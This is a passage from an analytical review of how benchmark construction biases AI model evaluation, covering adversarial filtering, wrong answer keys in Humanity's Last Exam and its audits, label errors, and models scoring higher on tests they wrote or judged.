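The filter clearly lowered the score of the model it was built against, the largest GPT-3. That model scored half as much on the filtered questions as on the unfiltered ones, a difference of 0.14, while no other model in the table differed by more than 0.09. It still scored above zero, partly because the filter removed only questions that the model answered correctly every time.

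The main finding largely holds on the unfiltered questions. The largest GPT-3 still scored well below the smallest. In a separate family that played no part in the filtering, GPT-J scored well below the smallest GPT-Neo. The largest GPT-2 and UnifiedQA models also scored lower than the smallest in their families. But the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was no longer the least truthful of its family, since the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower. With 380 questions, each score has a sampling error of up to about 0.02, so the order of those two is uncertain.

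The unfiltered questions are an imperfect control because GPT-3 indirectly shaped them too. Lin and colleagues wrote them after learning what fooled GPT-3, and chose questions they expected models to get wrong.

The team also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so that "Where did fortune cookies originate?" became a question about chocolate chip cookies. Larger models did better on these versions, so the form of the questions is unlikely to have caused their low scores on the originals. Scores stayed much the same when the team paraphrased the original questions.

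Another objection, unrelated to filtering, is that small models may have scored as more truthful because they evaded more questions. "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer, and about 27% of the smallest GPT-3's answers were uninformative, compared with 2% for the largest. Evasion cannot be the whole explanation, though, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid answering.

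Later models did not continue the downward trend. Lin and colleagues report that among newer models, including Gopher and InstructGPT, the largest sizes did better again on the multiple-choice version, though scores improved slowly with size. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before training on human feedback and much better afterwards. That fits the original claim that size alone would do little for truthfulness. The filter exaggerated how badly the largest GPT-3 did, but it probably didn't create the pattern.

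### Does the test still cover the task?

Even a filter that treated all models equally could leave a poor test. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that filtering can remove items that test skills the task requires but the model used for filtering has. The remaining items then measure that model's weaknesses rather than ability at the task.

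A reading test might have 100 items about negation and 100 about dates. If the adversary answers 95 of the negation items and 50 of the date items correctly, filtering removes those and leaves 5 items on negation and 50 on dates. A new model that fails every negation item would lose half the marks on the full test, but only 5 out of 55, or 9%, on the filtered test.

This gives developers a bad incentive. A new model can top the ranking by making fewer errors than the adversary or merely by making different ones, because the items that would reveal its new errors are no longer in the test. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could exploit this by avoiding all the data the adversary was trained on, producing a model that is "different without being better". They also point out that any model that makes mistakes would fail a test consisting entirely of its own mistakes, so failing such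 a test is weak evidence of its ability.

*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) describes a related problem called *adversarial benchmark contamination*. Builders choose new items because earlier systems failed them, developers then build and test new systems on those items, and the benchmark gradually stops representing the original problem. Unlike ordinary contamination, this can happen without any answers leaking.

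They also work out when the damage is reversible. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = sum over difficulty levels of (share of items at that level × accuracy at that level)

Suppose a model answers 95% of easy items and 50% of hard ones correctly. On a test with 80% easy items, it scores 86%. If the builders change the mix to 80% hard items, it scores 59%. Anyone who knows the two mixes can recover the 86% by reweighting the results to match the original mix, if the builders chose items at random within each difficulty level. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues confirmed that this works in experiments with three image-recognition datasets.

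A filter based on one model's failures breaks that condition. Among the hard items, it keeps the ones that model A fails, so A's accuracy on hard items drops from 50% to near zero, and no reweighting can restore it. The estimate for an unrelated model is less distorted but can still be wrong. Reweighting therefore suits tests whose builders measured difficulty across many models, but it does little to correct the score of a model used as the filter, which needs correction most.

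### The case for using varied adversaries

Defenders of filtering can reply that the items are harder for everyone, as Phang and colleagues found. Hard items also make a test more efficient. Bowman and Dahl themselves note that a few thousand items can normally detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, while detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They prefer to make benchmarks harder and larger, with more reliable labels, without selecting items by a model's failures. They would accept adversarial competitions, in which people try to fool each of several systems and compare how hard that is, because every system then faces questions aimed at it.

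A second defence is that filtered tests separate models well. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) makes this claim for AdvQA, a set of questions from competitions in which people wrote questions and then competed against models to answer them. Its builders used the human responses to check that the questions were hard for models in particular, not for everyone. This check guards against bad questions, but a test can separate models well and still rank them in the wrong order. The filtered test at the start of this section, for example, separated three equal models by 60 points.

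Phang and colleagues suggest addressing the bias more directly by combining several different adversary models in one filter. This might reduce the penalty on any single model, but it requires more computation. How well it works depends on the rule for deciding which items to keep.

*ARCH-B* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, screened 2,200 questions with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1. It selected for manual review the 1,013 questions that at most two of the four models answered correctly. At least two models from different developers had to fail each question, so one model's peculiar mistake was not enough to select it. The four models averaged only 36% on the selected questions, so a fifth model with different weaknesses would have an advantage over all of them.

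*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of finding and using information in a collection of documents, used a weaker rule. The builders started with 246 questions and removed the 113 that both of their agents, one running on Claude Opus 4.5 and the other on GPT-5.1, had answered correctly. Each agent lost 113 correct answers, so on that run the filter could not change which of the two came first. It could still change how they ranked against others. Suppose both agents and a third agent not used in the filter had each answered 180 of the 246 correctly, but the third had missed 20 of the 113. The first two would score 50% on the remaining 133 questions and the third 65%. The builders kept the removed questions in a fuller version of the test, so readers can check whether models rank differently on the two versions. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, applied the same rule to its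 multiple-choice questions, with GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet as the filter.

Other recent tests have less protection. *EuroExec* used a grader from a different developer than the model answering the questions, so that the grader wouldn't favour its own family. But it used only Claude Haiku 4.5's failures to decide which questions were hard enough to keep. Wei and colleagues used only OpenAI models as adversaries for SimpleQA, which could put that company's models at a disadvantage against other developers' models, though by how much is unknown.

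### Evidence from current models

Few studies have tested this effect on current language models. None from 2025 or 2026 appears to have filtered the same questions with many recent models in turn and compared the resulting ranks, as Phang and colleagues did with earlier models. Developers had to train those earlier models for each task, so today's chat models might not lose the same number of places.

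The nearest large-scale evidence is indirect. *RankLLM* (2026) examined the answers of 30 models to 35,550 questions and looked for questions where one model family accounted for more than 90% of the measured difficulty and at least two of its members failed. Only 246 questions (0.69%) met both conditions, and none were among the 1,000 hardest. Even if the same family accounted for all 246, they would make up only about 3% of the failures of a model that missed one question in five.

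This counts against families having large private blind spots, and it suggests that requiring failures from several developers' models would remove most of them. It does not rule out the penalty in the three-model example, which requires only that B fail more of A's items than C does. B failed 140 and C failed 80, and many of those may have been the same items. Kim and colleagues found a similar difference, in that models from the same developer agreed more often in their mistakes.

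Some current filters instead push scores up. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept only harmful requests that models from at least two of five families had refused. Refusing is the safe response, so this filter selects questions on which those families already behave well. To check for bias, the paper compared 15 models from the five families with three outsiders: Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. It reasoned that systematic bias would put all five families above the outsiders' average. But families can also differ in actual safety, and with only three outsiders, a gap in either direction would be hard to attribute to the filter.

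*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a physics dataset built with a similar filter. Its builders kept only the problems that GPT-5 solved, in one attempt for easier problems and within three for hard ones. They expect the dataset to favour GPT-5's family and say this would affect its validity as a benchmark, so they intend the problems only for training.

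## Does selecting questions that models fail also select wrong answer keys?

An adversary model's answer can differ from the key because the question is hard or because the key is wrong. The filter keeps the item either way, so a filtered test has a larger share of wrong keys than the drafts it came from.

### How a 5% error rate becomes 34%

Suppose a team drafts 10,000 items, of which 9,500 are sound and 500 (5%) have wrong keys. If the adversary answers 90% of the sound items correctly, the filter keeps the other 950. It also keeps all 500 wrong-key items, provided the adversary never gives the same false answer as the key.

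The finished test has 1,450 items, and about 34% of them have wrong answer keys. A perfect solver would score about 66% on it (950 out of 1,450), compared with 95% on the original drafts.

The general formula is

wrong-key share of the test = e(1 − m) ÷ [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

where e is the share of drafts with wrong keys, a is the adversary's accuracy on sound items, and m is the share of wrong-key items on which the adversary gives the same false answer as the key.

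Filtering multiplies the ratio of wrong-key items to sound ones by (1 − m) ÷ (1 − a). In the example, the ratio rises tenfold, from 500:9,500 to 500:950. A more accurate adversary raises it further, because fewer sound items survive.

| Adversary's accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Wrong-key items kept | Wrong-key share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 10% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 500 | 21% |
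| 90% | 950 | 500 | 34% |
| 95% | 475 | 500 | 51% |
| 99% | 95 | 500 | 84% |

This is a problem for benchmark builders, who often filter because the leading models already answer nearly every question correctly. Requiring several models to fail each question usually makes the problem worse, since even fewer sound questions pass. SimpleQA used a much milder rule, requiring at least one of four models to fail.

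Reviewers can bring the share of wrong keys back down, but they have to be very thorough. In the example, they would need to find 450 of the 500 wrong keys to return to 5%. Looking for them after filtering takes less work, because there are 1,450 items to check instead of 10,000.

### Which wrong keys survive

In practice m is above zero, because models and question-writers share some misconceptions. If the adversary gives the same false answer as the key on 200 of the 500 wrong-key items, the filter counts those answers as correct and drops the items. The test then has 300 wrong keys among 1,250 items, or 24%.

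The filtered test is cleaner, but its remaining errors do more harm to good models. The filter removes items whose wrong key matches the adversary's answer and keeps items whose wrong key doesn't, including some that the adversary answered correctly. For example, an answer key might say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the adversary also answers Sydney, the filter drops the item. If it answers Canberra, the item stays, and every later model that gives the correct answer loses a mark.

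A weaker model can score higher than a perfect solver. On the 1,450-item test, a perfect solver scores 66%. A model that answers only 760 of the 950 sound items correctly would score 70% if it also repeated the question-writers' mistakes on 250 of the 500 wrong-key items, perhaps because it learned from the same faulty sources. When a model writes the key itself, the wrong answers in the key are its own, so they raise its score.

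### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anyone whose question they accepted.

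Contributors had to supply an answer and a detailed solution with each question. Before a question could be submitted, Phan and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and added o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. GPT-4o also judged each response against the contributor's answer. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

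This gate checked whether models' answers matched the contributor's, not whether the contributor's answer was correct. A question could also get through if GPT-4o, the judge, marked a correct answer wrong because it was in a different form.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the peer-reviewed version by the organisers and contributors, reports more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. About 13,000 questions passed the gate, 6,000 of those became candidates, and 2,500 make up the public test. The organisers keep a further set private.

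Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews and helped its writer improve it. Organisers and trained experts then approved the final selection. But Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a question that needs graduate-level expertise. After release, the organisers offered rewards for reporting errors and recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full.

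Even a low error rate among the drafts could have become a high one among the questions that passed. If all 70,000 attempts had been separate questions, 3% had wrong keys, and all of those passed, then 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 16%, would have had wrong keys. This is only a rough illustration, because many attempts were probably new versions of the same question, and reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000. But it suggests that many errors could have got through even if contributors were careful.

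The gate may also have encouraged new errors. Phan and colleagues told contributors to adjust a question, for instance by adding options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. A contributor who wants a prize and keeps adjusting until every model fails may make the question harder, but may also make it ambiguous.

### How many of the keys are wrong?

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that 29 ± 3.7% of them had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) gives the number of questions as 321 and reports that the literature supported about half of the answers, while about 20% depended on interpretation.

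One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it, it is predicted to be a solid, and published figures for Earth's noble gases leave it out.

Another question asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The keyed answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the US standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately. FutureHouse also found slides online that could mislead a reader into answering one hour, and noted that AI research tools often give that answer. If its reading is right, a model gets credit for the answer the slides suggest and not for the one the standard supports.

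FutureHouse blamed the incentives. Contributors had to make models fail, and reviewers did not have to check the answers fully.

The organisers then published their own estimates. Phan and colleagues describe two audits, each of 300 questions, in which experts reviewed the questions and the original writers could reply to objections. After the first audit, the team removed or revised questions with similar faults. The second audit found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%.

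Much of the gap between 18% and 29% seems to come from the rule for counting an error. When Phan and colleagues counted every question that at least one expert objected to, their error rate rose from 18% to 25%, just below FutureHouse's range of 25.3% to 32.7%. The two reviews also covered slightly different subjects, and only the organisers let the question-writers reply to objections.

Allowing a reply is reasonable, because in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed and that confirmed the answer. But the writers had a stake in keeping their questions. Phan and colleagues add that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so outsiders may be unable to confirm them from the literature. That may be true, but an answer that outsiders cannot check is a weak basis for marking a model wrong.

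Both figures measure wrong keys only indirectly, because experts can disagree about a correct answer and published papers can be mistaken. Even by the organisers' lower estimate, experts dispute roughly one key in six or seven.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes FutureHouse's audit as human review combined with AI-backed analysis. Ríos identifies the AI as Crow, FutureHouse's own agent. FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that both people and AI had validated. If Crow's agreement with a key helped a question into that set, Crow and related models will probably score higher on it, which would be the opposite of the bias that an adversarial filter creates.

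### Repairing the exam with help from models

In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba published *HLE-Verified*, a more thorough check that covered all 2,500 public questions. They passed 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain, mostly because they lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them.

Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, and others corrected notation, so fewer than 1,143 keys were wrong. When the answer itself was at fault, it was usually incorrect rather than incomplete or vague. Incorrect answers made up about 70% of the answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

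According to the paper's summary, eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher after the repairs. Its results table lists only seven models, with gains of 7.8 to 11.5 points on the text-only questions. The last two columns of the table below cover only questions whose wording or answer the team changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
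|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The paper's text gives slightly different gains for several models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max also have identical original scores in both columns, which may be a copying error.

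The table lets readers estimate how many repairs affected scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 10.0 points overall. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions are about 26% of the total. The same calculation also gives about 26% for four of the other six models.

Before the repairs, the models' answers matched the original keys on only 8% to 20% of the changed questions, as would be expected if the gate had removed most of the wrong keys that matched the models' answers. After the repairs, every model scored higher on the changed questions than on the test as a whole. Many of the changed questions may have been fairly easy and passed the gate only because their keys were wrong.

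Another, less comfortable explanation is that the repairs moved the keys towards the answers models tend to give. Models took part at every stage. First, outside experts judged each question, several leading models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts decided whether to pass it. For flawed questions, two independent teams of experts and some models then proposed repairs, and in-house experts chose or combined them.

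Zhai and colleagues call the models' output auxiliary evidence and say that experts had the final word, but their published prompts suggest a larger role for models. One prompt has a model act as a repair expert and supply the correct answer, another has a model act as the "final adjudicator" and choose among three proposed repairs or reject them all, and a third has a model audit the result. The paper does not report how many of the new answers were first proposed by a model, or by which models.

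Some of the corrections are hard to dispute. The original answer key for one question attributed a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, to the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve's nucleus lies.

Another repair, to a question about speculative decoding, is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asked what share of proposals the target should accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because the hardware computes the two steps a little differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. The question's writer could reply that it was about real hardware. Since the question passed the gate, the models there must mostly have given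 some other answer, quite possibly 1.

There is no sign that the repairs favoured Alibaba's own model. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, and four of the other six models gained more. But the models that helped with the repairs may have come from any developer, and all seven models in the table may share the same mistakes. To separate the two explanations, experts could solve a random sample of the changed questions without seeing any model's answer.

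Wrong keys can also inflate calibration error, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Phan and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and reported calibration errors of 73 to 89 on a scale from 0 to 100, which they took as a sign that models confidently make things up. After the repairs, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions, but only from 45 to 36 on all text-only questions, so wrong keys explain some but not most of the apparent overconfidence.

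### How close are models to the ceiling?

If every disputed answer key is wrong, a perfect solver would score about 85% on HLE by the organisers' figure of 15.4%, and about 71% on its chemistry and biology questions by FutureHouse's figure.

Scores in early 2026 were well below that. The peer-reviewed HLE paper reported 25.3% for GPT-5, and the best score on the original questions in Zhai and colleagues' table was 40.4%, for Gemini 3 Pro. Wrong keys lower these scores by several points but do not yet prevent models from improving. Newer models will be closer to the ceiling, where a gap of a few points between two models may depend on how each answers the faulty questions.

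A model can exceed the ceiling only by matching false keys. The gate removed most of the false keys that its own models would have matched, so a later model has few ways to match the rest without having seen the published answers. One way is to rely on the same faulty sources as the question-writers. The peer-reviewed paper lists models released after HLE separately because their developers had access to the questions.

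### Filtered items are the ones people disagree about

Most filtered tests, unlike HLE, have no experts to consult. Five crowd workers labelled each evaluation item in SNLI and the similar MNLI, and a label counts as correct if at least three workers chose it. Phang and colleagues used these votes to see what kinds of item AFLite leaves in a test.

The workers agreed less on the surviving items, and agreement fell further as the adversary became stronger. On these two datasets, the number of surviving items did not fall steadily with stronger adversaries, so it does not fully explain the decline in agreement. Agreement was high on the items that the filter removed in its first round, whichever adversary the team used.

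The study could not determine whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Any of these would lower agreement, but only difficult items belong in a test that counts one answer as correct. The pattern matches the formula, in which a more accurate adversary leaves a larger share of faulty items. It also fits the drop in human accuracy after Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI.

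Phang and colleagues point out that combining several adversaries would not solve this problem, because low agreement appeared with every adversary. They suggest collecting more votes on the disputed items and having models predict how people's answers split. A model would then get credit for identifying an ambiguous item.

### Can wrong labels change which model wins?

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) suggests that wrong labels in ordinary test sets can make benchmark results unreliable if there are enough of them. It examined ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. A program flagged labels to which a trained model assigned a low probability, and crowd workers checked all the flagged items or, for the two largest datasets, a sample of them. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The figure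 for ImageNet was about 6%, but a later expert check that included unflagged images suggested it was closer to 20%.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image models on ImageNet as a whole, but it largely reversed the ranking when Northcutt and colleagues scored the models only on the mislabelled images whose labels they could correct. With the original labels, NASNet, a large model, came first and ResNet-18, a small one, came last. With the corrected labels, NASNet fell to 29th and ResNet-18 rose to first. They suggest that larger models had learned the systematic mistakes in the labels.

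HLE-Verified shows a milder version of the same pattern. Across all the text-only questions, the repairs broke one tie but otherwise left the seven models in the same order. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

Northcutt and colleagues then randomly removed correctly labelled images, so that mislabelled ones made up more of the test. Once the mislabelled share had risen from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Reaching that share requires removing about 70% of the correctly labelled images. A filter whose adversary is 90% accurate removes 90% of them, so it could easily produce that share of errors. But it would also remove the mislabelled images on which the adversary repeats the wrong label, so large models would gain less from the mistakes they had learned.

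The size of the reversal is also uncertain. ResNet-50 helped flag the ImageNet errors, and the crowd workers chose between the original label and one that ResNet-50 considered likely. On the images where they preferred ResNet-50's suggestion, ResNet-18 ranked first and ResNet-50 second. Part of the two models' lead may come from ResNet-50's role in correcting the labels.

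## Do models score higher on tests they wrote?

A model should score higher on a test it wrote, unlike an adversary model, which usually loses points on the test it filters. Six recent studies offer evidence on this. Three found a clear advantage for the model that wrote the test, and a fourth found none for newer models from the same family. The other two provide less direct evidence.

### Measuring the advantage

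A high score on a model's own test proves little, because the test may be easy for every model. Yuan and colleagues therefore compare the model with a group of reference models:

relative performance = model's score on a test ÷ average score of the reference models on that test

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-written test of the same skill

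Suppose a model scores 77% on a test it wrote, and the reference models average 70%. Its relative performance is 77 ÷ 70 = 1.10. On a human-written test, the model and the reference group both score 60%, so its relative performance is 1.00. The self-bias is the difference between the two ratios, 0.10. The model scored 17 points higher on its own test, but the reference group also scored 10 points higher because that test was easier, which leaves the model an advantage of 7 points.

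Dividing by the average corrects for difficulty only if a harder test lowers every score in the same proportion. A strong model might score 90% on an easy test where the average is 75%, and 40% on a hard test where the average is 25%. Its relative performance is 1.2 on the first and 1.6 on the second. If it wrote the hard test and people wrote the easy one, the formula gives a self-bias of 0.4 even if writing the test gave the model no advantage. A weak model that writes an easy test gets a similar boost, because easy tests bring all the scores closer together. If strong models tend to write hard tests and weak models easy ones, all of them could appear self-biased.

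### Seven models and their own tests

Yuan and colleagues had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and gave each test to all seven. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each wrote 50 questions per subtopic, along with the answers. The study compared these tests with two human-written benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

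The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 70%, those figures would correspond to about 7 and 4 percentage points.

A statistical check detected contamination in two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Contamination distorts the figures for individual models, but it can't explain the averages, because the seven generators were also the seven reference models. Seven scores divided by their own average must average 1, so the human-written test subtracts 1 from the overall average whatever the models scored on it.

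A second experiment drew its reference models from a pool of 16 and gave similar results of 0.121 in mathematics, 0.080 in language understanding and 0.110 in commonsense reasoning. The "human" comparison for commonsense reasoning was HellaSwag, although a model wrote its wrong endings. With a simpler method of generating questions, the figures were 0.143, 0.115 and 0.109, so the effect does not depend on one set of prompts.

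The team then tried to separate three causes by changing one part of the test at a time.

| Possible cause | How the team isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The model writes the key for human-written questions | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Question domain | The model writes the questions; o3-mini rewords them and writes the key | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Language style | The model rewords human-written questions and the human key stays | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |

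Wrong labels, meaning mistakes in the answer key that the model that wrote it repeats when taking the test, make up 67% of the sum of the three parts of self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. In mathematics that sum is 0.137, more than the measured self-bias of 0.103, so the parts must overlap or partly cancel when they occur together. The parts' order of importance is clear, but their exact shares of the self-bias are not.

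The question-domain measurement called for people to reword and answer thousands of questions, but Yuan and colleagues used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, instead. It may make the same mistakes as the two GPT-4o models, and the question-domain figure would then include some of the wrong-label effect. The other two measurements used human-written questions, so the substitution did not affect the largest part.

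The wrong-label result also removes much of the concern about difficulty, because changing only the answer key, with the same questions, had an effect nearly as large as the full self-bias. In the generated mathematics tests, o3-mini marked about 12% of the keys as wrong, which is easily enough to produce a 7-point advantage.

### Writing and scoring translation tests

Xu and colleagues studied translation, which has no fixed answer key. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each built tests of translation into English from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish, languages for which models have relatively little training text. Each model wrote 200 short texts per language, with reference translations, from a prompt that varied the topic, length and style. All three models then translated the texts, and the model that wrote each test scored the translations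 from 1 to 6.

The scores rank the three translators on each text, with 1 as the best. The table shows the average ranks over the four languages.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test. Anyone choosing a translation system from one of these tests would have chosen its author.

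Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's average rank on its own test minus the average of its ranks on the other two. For Gemini this is 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457) ÷ 2 = −0.261. A negative number means the model ranked better on its own test, whereas Yuan and colleagues' formula gives a positive number in that case. GPT-4.1's figure was −0.294 and Claude's was −0.550. Self-bias was negative for every model in every language except for Gemini in Kurdish (0.005).

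This measure assumes that the rankings from other models' tests are correct, but those tests favour the models that wrote them too. Suppose three models are equally good, and each test ranks its author first and ties the other two for second, giving each of them a rank of 2.5. The correct result is a three-way tie with every model ranked 2, so each model gains one place on its own test. The formula gives 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, because it also counts the half place the model loses on each of the other tests. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure relative preference, not distance from the truth.

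In the Bemba results, GPT-4.1's average rank was 1.18 on its own test, 1.21 on Gemini's and 1.54 on Claude's. The first two are too close to tell apart, so nearly all of GPT-4.1's apparent self-bias comes from its worse rank on Claude's test. Claude's test may have been biased against GPT-4.1, without GPT-4.1's own test being biased in its favor.

To separate the effect of writing the texts from the effect of judging the translations, the team scored translations of the generated texts with MetricX-QE, a Google program that rates translations without a reference translation. They also had each model judge translations of human-written texts from FLORES-200, an existing translation benchmark.

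| What the model did | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judged the translations only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Did both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing a test and from judging compound, since all three models favoured themselves more when they did both than when they only wrote the test. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves even more when they only judged, so only Claude's figures clearly suggest that the biases add up. Judging alone had a larger effect than writing alone for all three models. The team warns against comparing the judging-only results directly with the others, because the texts were different.

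MetricX-QE and Gemini have the same developer, but this probably matters little. If MetricX-QE generally scored Gemini's translations too high, Gemini's rank would rise on all three tests, and the subtraction would cancel most of the effect.

When the models wrote a text and its translation together, their translations scored better than when they wrote only the text, which suggests that they avoided passages they would translate badly. This can't be the whole cause of their advantage on their own tests, because they still had an advantage on texts they had written without a translation.

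Xu and colleagues think the main cause is that each model writes in its own narrow way when it knows a language poorly. In Bemba and Aymara, texts by the same model resembled each other more than they resembled other models' texts, even when the topics differed. Some texts broke down into repetition. By the team's definition, 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's had at least ten repeated four-word sequences. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated the same word dozens of times, then translated the passage into a normal English sentence.

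The team argues that a model copes better than its rivals with its own repetitive text, but the evidence is slight. Going by the team's percentages, the repetition in Gemini's 89 repetitive texts survived in 77 of Gemini's own translations, 81 of GPT-4.1's and 84 of Claude's. A difference of four to seven texts can't explain much. Claude wrote no repetitive texts, yet it showed the largest self-bias when it did both jobs. The broader explanation, that narrow writing helps the model that produced it, has better support, because the writing advantage was smaller on subsets of more varied texts.

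When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba and Aymara, the writing-only figures were close to zero (0.02 for Gemini, 0.05 for GPT-4.1 and −0.08 for Claude). Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' fluency in English. All three followed the instruction to vary their texts, and none left a distinctive pattern.

Xu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with open-ended questions like those on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Here too the models wrote the questions, answered them and scored the answers. In English and Korean, the self-bias figures for Gemini and Claude lay between −0.04 and 0.07, but GPT-4.1's were −0.205 and −0.208, about the same as its −0.218 in Bemba. The paper describes self-bias in English and Korean as near zero, although it counted a GPT-4.1 figure of −0.202 in the translation experiment as significant.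 Fluency may reduce self-bias for some models, but evidently not for GPT-4.1.

High scores can also hide the effect. In a trial on Chinese-to-English translation, every average score was above 5.5 out of 6, which left almost no room for favouritism. Each model that wrote a test still gave itself the highest score.

The study covers three models and two tasks, mostly in languages the models know poorly, so its results may not carry over to an English test of law or medicine. It also found such tests useful for ranking other models. When the three models tested weaker open models in Bemba, all three ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third. A model's advantage on a test it wrote matters most when it is compared with close rivals.

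### Changing the author of a test for judges

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed only the generator in their procedure. Their benchmark measures how well models work as judges. For each item, the generator writes two conversations between a user and an AI assistant about the same document, and puts one flaw, such as an invented answer or a needless refusal, into one turn of one conversation. A judge earns credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and which of seven types of flaw the turn contains. The generator's instructions fix the answer key in advance, so the key does not depend on how the generator would judge the finished conversations.

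OpenAI's gpt-5.5 wrote and checked the published version of the test. Of the 21 judges, Google's gemini-3.1-pro came first, gpt-5.5 second and Anthropic's opus-4.7 eleventh. The team then had opus-4.7 write a second version from the same pool of documents. On this version, gpt-5.5 fell to seventh and opus-4.7 rose to third. Gemini-3.1-pro stayed first, and the 19 judges that wrote neither version kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979 (1 would mean an identical order).

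The second set had only 107 usable pairs of conversations, compared with 652 in the first, so chance could have moved some ranks. In the published Elo ratings, third and ninth place are only 93 points apart. If the other judges' ratings had not changed, gpt-5.5 would have had to lose at least 170 points to fall to seventh, and opus-4.7 would have had to gain about 200 to reach third. The published margins of error, scaled up for the smaller set, are roughly ±170 points for gpt-5.5's change and ±115 for opus-4.7's. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain opus-4.7's rise, but gpt-5.5's fall would be less convincing on its own.

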